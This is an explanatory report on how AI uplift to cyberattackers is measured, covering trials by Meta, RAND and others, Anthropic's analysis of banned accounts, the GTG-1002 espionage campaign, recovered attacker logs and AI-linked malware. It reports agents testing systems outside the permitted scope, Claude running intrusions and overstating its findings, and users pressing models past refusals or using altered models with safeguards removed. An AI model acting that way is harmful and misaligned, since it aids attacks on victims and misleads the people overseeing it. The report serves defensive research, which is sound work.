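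An early study at Meta shows how much the measures can differ on the same data. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and half were technical people without that experience, whom the study called novices. Each spent an hour attacking a practice machine using a search engine, then an hour on a different machine using a search engine and Llama 3 405B, a Meta chatbot with no safeguards. An attack had four phases, from scanning the network to taking full control.

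The novices completed 39 phases with the chatbot and 32 without it, a rise of 22%. The 31 novices could have completed 124 phases in each hour, so their completion rate rose by less than 6 percentage points. Where they reached the same phase both times, they were on average 9 minutes and 12 seconds faster with the chatbot. No novice took full control of a machine in either hour, so the measured uplift for complete attacks was zero. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the chatbot but were 1 minute and 44 seconds faster per phase.

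People's own reports are a poor measure of how much AI helped them. Of the 31 novices, 22 said they learned faster or more efficiently with the chatbot, but participants' ratings barely correlated with the time they saved.

### How a trial isolates AI's effect

Meta randomised which machine people attacked first, but not whether they started with or without AI. Everyone in its study worked without the chatbot for the first hour and with it for the second, so some of the novices' gain could have come from practice. Other things could have hidden a gain, such as meetings that cut into the second hour. One participant also let the chatbot finish long answers so that the observers would have the complete output.

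A randomised trial assigns people by chance to work either with AI or without it. The group without AI is the **control group**. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in skill, patience and everything else, so a large enough difference in results is probably due to AI.

The control group needs rules against using AI. Banning the internet altogether would make the comparison unrealistic, but search engines now show AI-written answers, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that participants may also use commercial chatbots after hours. If the control group gets help from AI, the measured uplift shrinks. The standard also warns about motivation. A volunteer on a fixed fee may give up much sooner than a criminal who expects a ransom.

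Researchers often sort participants into **skill tiers** before the trial, because an average over everyone could hide a large gain for beginners. But each comparison then has fewer people, which reduces the trial's **statistical power**, the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

Suppose that 30% of novices finish a task without AI and 48% finish it with AI. A trial with 40 novices in each group has about a 39% chance of producing a statistically significant result by the usual standard, p < 0.05. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 110 novices in each group. For a smaller effect, a rise from 30% to 35%, the same 80% chance would take nearly 1,400 in each. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter standard for new claims, p < 0.005, which would increase the group size needed to detect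 the rise from 30% to 48% from about 110 to about 190.

### The RAND trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned RAND to run with less experienced attackers in mind. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, in which one step leads to the next. The chains covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours. Half of them could use AI models as chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

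Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. RAND's estimates of AI's effect on completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant in any skill tier.

This does not prove that AI made no difference. A result is not significant when chance alone could fairly easily have produced a gap of that size. In the illustration with 40 novices per group, a measured gain of 18 points has a 95% interval from about −3 to 39, which is consistent with AI doing slight harm and with AI more than doubling the success rate. RAND had at most 79 people in either group before dividing them by skill, so its estimates for each tier must also be quite imprecise.

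The difficult chains are more informative. If none of 40 people with AI completes a chain, the true success rate is unlikely to be above about 7%. Near-zero completion is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not let large numbers of novices carry out those attacks in a day. But a sample of this size is too small to detect a rise from one success in a thousand to one in a hundred, which could matter if thousands of people were trying.

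RAND also found that, among participants who completed a challenge, novices finished 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These ratios were not statistically significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed.

Leaving out people who don't finish can badly distort a speed ratio. Suppose ten novices attempt a task without AI and only two finish, one in two hours and the other in four, for an average of three hours. If the same ten people had AI, those two might finish in one hour and two hours, while three who would have failed without it finish in six hours each. The average among finishers would then be 4.2 hours, so AI would appear to slow people down, even though it halved the time of the first two and let three more finish. The ratio can also make AI look too helpful, if the slower people using it get frustrated and drop out. For its significance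 tests, Meta used a method that avoids much of this problem by tracking the share of all participants, including those who never finished, who had completed a phase at each moment.

AI helped the novices in RAND's study most with the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, rather than improving their work equally at every step. Scoring only complete chains would miss this effect. The researchers advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer.

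The safeguards on the models probably lowered the result. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times. RAND therefore measured the effect of models with their safeguards on, which is what most users get. Someone running an open-weight model with its safeguards removed would lose less time to refusals, but the model might be weaker.

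### Whether novices gain the most

When AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones, the gap between them narrows, which researchers call **skill-levelling**. RAND's estimates of 18 and 5 points fit this pattern, as do Meta's results, but RAND rightly calls its evidence limited. Both of its estimates are imprecise, and the 13-point difference between them combines their uncertainty.

The technical participants may also have had less room to improve. If 90% of them could complete the easiest chain without AI, AI could add at most 10 percentage points, and even a 5-point gain would halve their failure rate.

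Data from a large competition suggested the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day, 36-challenge contest run by Hack The Box. It compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams gained considerably from AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. But nobody assigned the teams to use AI, so the experienced teams with agents may have been stronger to begin with. Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that skill still matters.

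*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analyses 2,299 messages that contestants exchanged with an AI assistant during a live contest. Knowledge of security and familiarity with language models both affected how well people worked with the assistant. Cisco's Talos threat researchers have also found that what attackers get from AI depends on their skill.

These findings may be compatible. A beginner stuck on an easy task can gain a lot from an explanation that an expert doesn't need. On a hard task, the AI may propose a dozen things to try, and it takes some skill to see which are a waste of time. If so, how much AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts depends on how hard the task is and how much direction the AI needs. The amount of direction it needs changed a great deal in 2026.

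### An agent attempts the same challenges

In June 2026, a month after publishing the trial, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers wrote prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only to deal with processes that had hung.

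RAND concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now carry out attacks that non-experts could not in 2025. The argument depends on four premises, and some have stronger evidence than others.

1. Novices cannot complete the harder chains unaided. The trial's control group supports this directly, and there is little reason to think that novices improved by the following spring.
2. The chatbots of 2025 did not change this. The trial supports this too, at least for people with eight hours and models that sometimes refused.
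3. By April 2026, Claude Code could complete the same chains. RAND observed this, with one complication. One model took advantage of progress that a different model had already made on a target, so it had an easier task than the people in the trial.
4. A novice could get Claude Code to do the same. This is likely, but RAND did not test it with novices. Its researchers knew that the challenges had solutions and could recognise a stuck process.

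If all four hold, a novice's uplift on the harder chains went from almost nothing to almost the maximum in less than a year. The trial's findings about 2025 chatbots would still be correct, but they would no longer be much use for judging the threat from AI. They were out of date before RAND published them. Agents have kept improving since. In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range AISI had built.

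The follow-up does not show why the results changed, because RAND simultaneously switched to newer models and to a tool that acts by itself. Running a 2025 model as an agent, or Opus 4.6 as a chatbot, would help separate the two effects. If a 2025 model succeeded as an agent, that would mean the models in the trial already had the ability and the participants had failed to draw it out.

Nobody was defending the targets, just as in AISI's ranges. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now", but they call for future tests to include active defenders. A novice who attacked a real company could also lose their account with the AI provider.

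Trials in biology have had the same timing problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts of a 2025 trial in which chatbots had not substantially increased novices' success at laboratory work. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that 2026 models were more accurate. In a post about that trial, METR (2026) argues that rigorous long-term studies don't fit commercial release schedules, and proposes new trials every six months. Even that frequency would barely have been enough in RAND's case, since the last participants finished in January and the agents could do the tasks by April.

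### When the agent does most of the work

When people use a capable agent, the result may depend mainly on the agent. Suppose the agent alone completes a task with probability *a*, and a share *q* of people can obtain it, start it and point it at a target. If those people then leave it to work, and the others achieve nothing, their success rate with AI is

p₁ = q × a

and the uplift is q × a − p₀. A person's hacking skill now matters only through p₀, which is what he could do without AI. If *q* is 1 and *a* is 0.9, a novice who would succeed 1% of the time gains 89 points, while an expert who would succeed 70% of the time gains 20. In this extreme case, skill-levelling is simply arithmetic. An uplift study then tells you little more than a capability test and a human baseline would, except whether ordinary people can operate the agent.

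Real agents may still benefit from a person's help. To find out, a study needs to compare people alone, people with the agent, and the agent alone. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a trial of roughly this kind on penetration testing. They formed 20 pairs of people with similar experience and randomly chose which member of each pair could use AI. Pairing makes a small trial better able to detect an effect, because it removes much of the variation due to skill.

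Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical simulated network, with an internet-facing outer zone and internal networks behind it. Those with AI used Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it seldom refused authorised security work. Participants earned 1 to 8 points for each security finding, depending on its severity. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

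| | People alone (20) | People with agent (20) | Agent alone (1 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Got into the internal networks | 15% | 65% | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted scope | 10% | 75% | Yes |

The people with AI clearly did better, scoring higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is statistically significant even in such a small trial. Their rate of getting into the internal networks was also 50 percentage points higher. A rough 95% interval for that difference, ignoring the pairing, runs from 24 to 76 points, so the effect was probably large but its size is uncertain. The size of the gain in scores also depends on the measure used. AI multiplied the average score by about 2.5 but the median score by 4.3, because a few people did very well without it.

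The agent alone scored higher than the average person who used it, but it earned all its points in the outer zone, so its score is weak evidence that people got in the way. Yu and colleagues suggest that people and AI together made progress that neither could easily make alone. The trial strongly supports the claim that people got further with the agent than without it, but the evidence that the agent needed people is a single run of the agent alone. Seven of the 20 people who had the agent also failed to get past the outer zone. If the agent alone had the same chance of success as those 20 people, it would fail about one run in three.

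The participants intervened 1,131 times, or about 57 times each, and in nearly half of those interventions they told the agent what to do next. RAND's researchers did little more than restart stuck processes. The difference might be due to the model or to the task. RAND's challenges had definite answers, while these participants had to decide what was worth attacking and when they had enough proof.

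The scores don't reflect some of AI's effects. Participants with AI made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted scope, most of them by four people, while participants without AI made 8. Such attempts are a serious problem for a professional tester, who could break the law or disrupt a client's business. A criminal has no permitted scope, so he would get the benefit of AI without this problem. Participants without AI also made 16 findings, one of them critical, that nobody with AI made.

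Agents also make it harder to measure time saved. An attack might take an agent eight hours but need perhaps ten minutes of a person's attention, leaving that person free to start several others. Researchers therefore need to record how much people did as well as how long the task took. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a competition in which teams entered under defined levels of autonomy and submitted their conversation logs and records of what their agents had done.

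In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had worked on uplift studies. The interviewees said that both the models and their users' habits were changing quickly. In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 people with penetration-testing experience had used AI for that work in the past year, so a control group without AI would no longer represent them. Trials will increasingly have to compare a new model with an older one.

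### Trials with defenders

Defenders can be easier to study than attackers, because researchers can give them their ordinary work. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft AI agent that helps analysts check suspicious emails reported by staff. Analysts with the agent correctly identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. Bono works for Microsoft, and "up to" suggests that 6.5 is the most favourable figure.

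That figure also combines different kinds of help, so it does not mean that analysts' judgement became 6.5 times better. The agent sorted the queue and explained its verdicts, and Bono found that both contributed to the gain. Analysts who see the most likely attacks first will catch more per minute at the start, even if they would have caught the same ones by the end of the day. Catching them sooner is valuable when an attack is spreading or there is no time to read everything.

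*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025), a smaller study of 58 people, found that the type of improvement depended on the task. With AI, people checking for phishing raised fewer false alarms, while people looking for intrusions missed fewer of them. A single accuracy score would not show this difference, which matters because a missed intrusion can cost a company far more than a false alarm.

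Repairing vulnerable code is harder to score, because a program can pass its tests and still be unsafe. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant fixes two vulnerable programs by hand and two with a language model, with 30 minutes for each. Some participants fix a given program by hand and others fix it with the model, so differences between programs are less likely to be mistaken for an effect of AI. Participants can run one set of tests as often as they like. The researchers then run a hidden set on the final version to catch fixes that pass the visible tests but leave the flaw in place. Without the hidden tests, an AI that often produced such fixes would appear to make people better at security.

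## Observed use: what AI companies and recovered logs show attackers doing

Researchers have two direct sources on what attackers ask AI to do, as opposed to what volunteers can do with it on tasks set by researchers in trials. AI companies can read the requests that banned accounts sent to their models, and investigators sometimes find the logs that AI coding tools leave on an attacker's machine.

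An AI company's records stop when the attacker switches to another company's model, and they seldom show what happened to the victim. Investigators often find recovered logs alongside the attacker's tools, target lists and stolen files, which can show whether an attack worked. But they get such logs only from attackers who carelessly expose them. Someone who quietly builds a tool with an open-weight model may appear in neither source.

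### What 832 banned accounts asked for

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than these, but the researchers, who work there, chose the ones with enough detail to show which techniques the user wanted help with. They summarised each account's activity, identified the techniques and matched them to the ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics then in the catalogue.

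The observations include people who had Claude write code for a technique as well as people who had it carry the technique out, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR*, an annual study of data breaches that drew on most of the same accounts. Someone who asked for a password-stealing program and never ran it therefore counts the same as someone who stole passwords.

| Technique or tactic | What it means | Share of accounts |
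|---|---|---|
| Develop capabilities | Making attack tools, mostly malware | 69% (574 accounts) |
| Obfuscated files or information | Disguising code or data so that security software misses it | 64.7% |
| Data from local system | Collecting files from a breached machine | 55.9% |
| Impair defences | Disabling or tampering with security software | 54.9% |
| Process injection | Running malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
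| Lateral movement | Moving from machine to machine through a breached network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most of these people wanted help with programming. That partly reflects which accounts Anthropic examined, since 80% of them had misused its coding agent, Claude Code. The low figure for lateral movement doesn't show that attackers rarely move through networks. Some may never have got that far, and others may have done it by hand or with ordinary hacking tools, in which case Anthropic would have seen only the malware they asked for beforehand.

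### How Anthropic scores risk

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- **Threat, up to 35 points.** This covers how clear the user's bad intent was, how technically sophisticated he seemed, what other intelligence Anthropic had on him and what he did to avoid detection.
- **Vulnerability, up to 35 points.** This covers how far the model could enable the harm he asked for, and which interface he used. Coding agents and direct programming access earn the most points because they make it easier to automate an attack.
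- **Impact, up to 30 points.** This covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by investigators and by Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are automated systems that flag harmful requests.

The total places an account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

Risk formulas in security usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Someone who has used Claude to write working malware but has no known victim might get 25 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact, for a total of 50 rather than the zero that multiplication would give. Adding makes sense for a company that wants to catch people before they attack anyone. But the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed, as the researchers acknowledge.

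Accounts scored 46.8 on average, and the 54 that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. But they also say it is among the most heavily weighted activities in their scoring, so some of that gap comes from the weighting itself.

### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues think this suggests that AI is making it easier for attackers to carry out increasingly sophisticated operations.

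The rise is too large to be chance. If each half contained about 416 accounts, the 95% interval for the increase would run from about 16 to 29 percentage points. But Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts in Verizon's version of the data as high or critical, so nearly all of the rise came from accounts moving from "low" to "medium", unless the tiers changed between the two publications.

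A modest rise in scores could move that many accounts over the line. If the scores in each half form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, raising the average by 6 points out of 100 is enough to take the share above the line from 33% to 56%. A rise that small could have causes other than more dangerous attackers.

One possible explanation is the way Anthropic chose its cases. Attackers who work through an agent leave a long trail of commands, which provides more to analyse than a few questions to a chatbot. If attackers switched to agents during the year, more of them would have left enough detail to be included in the study, and they would have scored extra points for using an agent. However, accounts that used only the chatbot, only the coding agent or only direct programming access had similar risk profiles, which is some evidence against a large effect of this kind.

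Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection could also raise the share. A company that gets better at spotting intrusions into live networks will ban more of the people behind them, even if the number of such people hasn't grown.

Claude judged each user's technical sophistication from their prompts and use of tools. When an agent chooses the tools, a better model could make the same user look more skilled. Guru and colleagues removed this part of the score, and the order of the 832 accounts hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two rankings. Claude's grading of skill therefore probably explains little of the rise. But this test doesn't cover the safety classifiers. If Anthropic adjusted them during the year, later accounts could have earned more impact points for the same behaviour.

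The most serious difficulty is that nobody has counted all attackers. In a hypothetical sample of 400 accounts analysed by Anthropic, 134 are medium risk or higher and 266 are low. If 160 of the low-risk users then leave for a free open-weight model, the medium-or-higher share rises from 33.5% to 56% without one additional dangerous attacker. Guru and colleagues also state that the number of attackers using AI is growing. Percentages from a selected sample can't show this, though it may well be true.

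The data on techniques support a real but smaller change. From the first half to the second, account discovery (finding the user accounts on a breached system) rose by 8.9% and automated copying of stolen data rose by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. But the median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Attackers using Claude probably shifted somewhat towards work inside breached networks, but the 1.7-fold rise in the share above a line on Anthropic's scale does not mean that the danger rose 1.7-fold.

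### GTG-1002 and the limits of counting techniques

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

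The group's operators chose the targets and set several instances of Claude Code to work on them. The agents mapped networks, looked for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they collected. People stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

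GTG-1002 used 30 ATT&CK techniques across 13 tactics, compared with a median of 16 techniques. But dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Ranking accounts by number of techniques would therefore not have singled out GTG-1002, which Guru and colleagues consider the most dangerous account they have seen.

The count failed because ATT&CK uses the same entry for, for example, logging in to another machine remotely, whether a person does it once or an agent does it on several networks while deciding for itself where to go next. GTG-1002 was unusual because an AI linked the techniques together and made most of the decisions in between, and the version of ATT&CK that Anthropic used had no entry for that.

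Anthropic's score gives GTG-1002 the maximum of 100. This is weak evidence that the score works, because Anthropic published the score more than eight months after detecting the campaign and already knew the case was exceptional. A better test would be whether the next such group gets a high score before investigators identify it.

Anthropic also estimated, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, that AI did 80–90% of the campaign's tactical work. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, several per second, which no person could do by hand. That is good evidence that software was running the attack, but it doesn't show what the 80–90% is a share of. In the example above, if Claude worked for four hours and the person for ten minutes, the person contributed 4% of the time but also made the decision to attack.

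The 80–90% figure also doesn't measure uplift. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, and a state could have hired people to run them. Some of Claude's work was also worthless, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic's report lists no internet addresses, file fingerprints or other technical traces that a security firm could look for in its own telemetry.

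### Logs from attackers' own machines

Coding tools such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Gemini can leave a record of prompts on the user's computer. In August 2026 Cisco Talos published a study of such logs. Talos got the logs because attackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Talos sorted what it found into three categories. In the first, attackers used AI as a software engineer. One man, who seemed to understand little about programming, had AI build a tool for flooding targets with internet traffic. He appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic. In the second, attackers used AI to expand criminal operations. For example, a Russian-speaking fraudster built a chatbot to cheat people out of cryptocurrency. The third category was searching for vulnerabilities,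 often for "bug bounties", the rewards companies pay people who report flaws. The models' safeguards gave little protection in all three categories.

The third category includes people who were probably not attackers. One user had more than 40 findings from a private bug bounty programme, with careful notes on which systems he was allowed to test, and Talos thought he looked legitimate. In other cases, Talos couldn't tell whether the user had a client's permission or only claimed to have it. AI companies face the same uncertainty when they decide whom to ban, so any count of malicious users depends partly on how they treat these cases.

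Recovered files can show results that a list of techniques would leave out. A French-speaking operator used AI to turn public research on a flaw called React2Shell into a system for stealing passwords and source code. His target list had 9,180 machines, and he collected files from 54 of them (about 0.6%). Another user had AI build and run a password-guessing program, which tried around 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. Anthropic's method would record both as observed techniques, although only the first attack succeeded.

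The files are rarely complete, so they can also mislead. Talos recovered no conversations from the React2Shell operator, only his standing instructions to the AI, his tools and their output. In another case the logs held marketing emails that AI had drafted for a bulk mailer, but no evidence that he had sent them.

A third case shows that finding AI logs next to malware is not enough to establish that AI wrote the malware. A Turkish-speaking attacker had taken over file-sharing programs on other people's computers and was using them to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 machines connected at once. His server held many AI conversations in which he had the model repair services and change code, but none of them connected AI to making or spreading the mining tools.

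Talos selected its cases to show a range of activity and gave no total for the attackers or logs it had examined. Its study can therefore show that attackers use AI in a particular way, and sometimes how well that worked, but not how common it is. The study will also miss careful attackers.

### Does the attacker's skill still matter?

Talos and Anthropic appear to disagree about whether attackers' existing skill determines what they can do with AI. Talos found that it largely does. Novices produced tools that technically worked but did little, and couldn't improve them. Skilled users built effective attack platforms and automated systems for finding unknown flaws.

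In *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic found little connection between users' skill and the number of techniques they used. The least skilled accounts averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop summarised that report as finding that AI had removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals.

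Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Anthropic's figures of 16 and 20 describe the variety of help people asked for, and a beginner can ask for as many kinds as an expert. Talos looked at the quality of the results. Both can be right if AI lets beginners attempt nearly everything but experts still get much better results.

The September claim is about results, so it conflicts with Talos more directly, but it rests on unusual cases. Anthropic wrote that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found, as WDBO reported. These few cases show that a lone criminal can now perform like a state team, and RAND's success with an agent that needed almost no expert guidance makes that more believable. They don't show that the typical novice can do it.

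Talos judged people's skill from the same files that showed what they had achieved, and someone who achieves a lot will tend to look skilled. The judgement wasn't entirely circular, since some users showed their lack of skill by asking how to run the code that AI had written for them. A firmer test would need a measure of skill from before the person started using AI, which the trials in the previous section had but these logs lack.

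### What other companies count

OpenAI's threat reports, like Anthropic's case reports, describe accounts and groups the company has banned. Each case is evidence that someone tried to use a model in a certain way. The number of cases is a poor guide to trends, because it depends on how many investigators a company has and which cases it decides to publish.

Google also has evidence from the victims' side, through its security firm Mandiant. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations in 2025. Investigators who start from a breach can see what the attacker did and took, but they learn about any use of AI only if it left a trace. Google's threat intelligence group has reported some uses that can leave a trace, such as malware that queries a language model while it runs.

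Microsoft's quarterly email report counts phishing messages whether or not AI wrote them, so it can't show how much of a rise or fall is due to AI.

The security firm ReliaQuest tried to identify AI use from the incidents it had reviewed. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest*, reports that "clues pointed to" attackers using AI to make phishing pages and malicious tools, but that AI had not fundamentally changed how intrusions work. ReliaQuest also included attacks in which AI was only the bait, such as a fake download of a popular AI product. Attackers can do this without using AI, so a total of "AI-related incidents" could rise just because AI products have become popular.

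### What Verizon took from Anthropic's data

Verizon is unusual in having both the requests from 793 of Anthropic's banned accounts and its own large collection of breach records. It compared the two to see whether attackers' use of AI was visible in the breaches.

Of 837 observations of AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system, 44% were phishing and 32% were exploitation of vulnerabilities. Yet in Verizon's breach data, phishing's share of break-ins had barely changed for several years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against the organisations it studies. Better English may bring weaker groups' phishing up to a standard that staff already know how to resist.

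This is plausible, but the comparison is loose. According to the executive summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the breach data run from October 2024 to November 2025, so they overlap with the Anthropic accounts for only nine months. Phishing's share could also stay at 16% while the number of phishing breaches grew, if other breaches grew at the same rate. And Verizon leaves out fraud against individuals, who may be easier to fool with a well-written message than a company with trained staff and email filters.

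Verizon also checked whether attackers were using AI for rare techniques or familiar ones. For each AI-assisted technique it observed, it counted the malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue that used the same technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale methods that defenders already know how to detect.

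The test fits that conclusion but has two limits. Verizon points out that a completely new technique could not appear in the data, because Anthropic had sorted everything into existing ATT&CK entries. GTG-1002 would also look ordinary by this measure. The test also measures how rare a technique is in general, not how hard it was for the person who asked AI for help. A technique that 55 other programs use may still have been beyond a particular novice until AI wrote the code.

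Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of the breaches in the Verizon report, which made this the most common way in. The figure covers every breach that began with a software flaw, including any in which the attackers used no AI, but it has been confused with a measure of AI-assisted attacks. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) put it in the same sentence as a claim that AI was cutting the time attacks take from months to hours. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* then ran under a headline crediting AI with helping hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31% of recent breaches.

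## Tools built with AI: why the help often goes unrecorded

Writers who misread Verizon's 31% credited AI with a role in break-ins where nobody had shown it had one. The opposite mistake, leaving AI out where it did help, happens most easily when AI helped someone write an attack tool, because that work may be finished months before the first attack.

### Five meanings of "AI-powered"

Reports use phrases such as "AI-powered attack" for at least five different situations. Each leaves a different trace.

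| AI's part in the attack | Documented example | Who might have a record of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI helped to write the tool | LazyWiper, a data-erasing program from the 2025 attacks in Poland | The builder, and the company whose model he used |
| The tool calls a model when it runs | LAMEHUG, malware used by the Russian group APT28 | Whoever runs the model, and perhaps the victim's network logs |
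| An agent operates the tools | GTG-1002's espionage campaign with Claude Code | The AI company |
| The tool only borrows AI's name or appearance | Malware whose traffic imitates requests to a language model | Nobody, because no model took part |
| The attacker abuses the victim's own AI system | The Binance theft of October 2026 | The victim |

One attack can fit several rows. EvilTokens fits the first two, since its makers wrote it with AI and it called a model to read inboxes. According to MITRE, LAMEHUG can query a language model for commands to run on a computer it has already breached. That does not show whether its makers also used AI to write it.

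The same caution applies to Bluekit, the phishing kit with the built-in assistant. Varonis found that the assistant ran by default on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, that someone had altered to stop it refusing requests. The menu also offered GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini and DeepSeek, but Varonis could not get the commercial models to work. Bluekit therefore calls a model when it runs, but Varonis did not report that AI had written the kit. Varonis also listed the assistant among the add-ons, so a renter could probably run a whole campaign without using it.

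Bluekit had more than 40 templates in April, and by September it covered 97 brands in 176 variants, according to Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026). A developer could work at that speed with an AI coding tool, but a diligent developer could also do it without one.

The imitation traffic in the table comes from malware found by researchers at the internet company Akamai. The malware hides its communications among the requests that a company's staff and software send to language models. Akamai also mentions SesameOp, a backdoor (a program that gives an attacker hidden access) whose operators sent it commands through OpenAI's programming interface. Those attackers used a real AI service, but to carry messages rather than to ask a model for help. An analyst who searched for "malware that contacts an AI service" would find both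 LAMEHUG and SesameOp.

### The Binance theft

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost about $6.34 billion in late October 2026. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises the company's own account, which begins in June, when an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance found the software and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer and other developers. In September, a fake recruiter got another engineer to download an interview assignment that contained malicious code. By 20 October the hackers were using that engineer's computer to take over two more, and by 29 October they had reached the exchange's wallet tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied it.

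In June the engineer wanted to install an AI product, but that does not mean the attackers used AI. In October they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach the two extra computers, as the security executive Ori Segal explained in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) also lists the internal tool among the means of attack. How much the tool contributed is unclear, because hackers who already controlled one engineer's computer might have found another way to reach the others.

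Segal, whose company sells a system for spotting suspicious activity in video calls, said the attackers had carried out every other step by conventional means. "None of it required a model," he told the newspaper. He is probably right that those steps didn't need AI, but the hackers may have used it anyway. They could have used a model to write the malicious code or make up the recruiter's profile. MITRE lists another North Korean group, Contagious Interview, that appears to have used AI to generate images and text for its campaigns. If the Binance hackers did the same, the evidence would be on their own computers or in an AI company's logs, where Binance's investigators would have had little chance of finding it.

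If the internal tool ran on another company's model, even its abuse might have looked innocent to that company, because the requests would have come from Binance, an ordinary customer.

### Why building leaves so little behind

After a break-in, investigators can often recover the attacker's program and work out what it did, but they rarely get the computer it was written on. MITRE similarly warns, in its ATT&CK entry on attackers who obtain AI, that much of this activity happens where the target organisation can't see it.

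The builder and the attacker may also be different people. Malwarebytes describes Bluekit as a subscription service whose operator uses the name "petrushka". Police who arrest a subscriber might learn which kit he rented and how he paid, but he may not know how petrushka wrote it.

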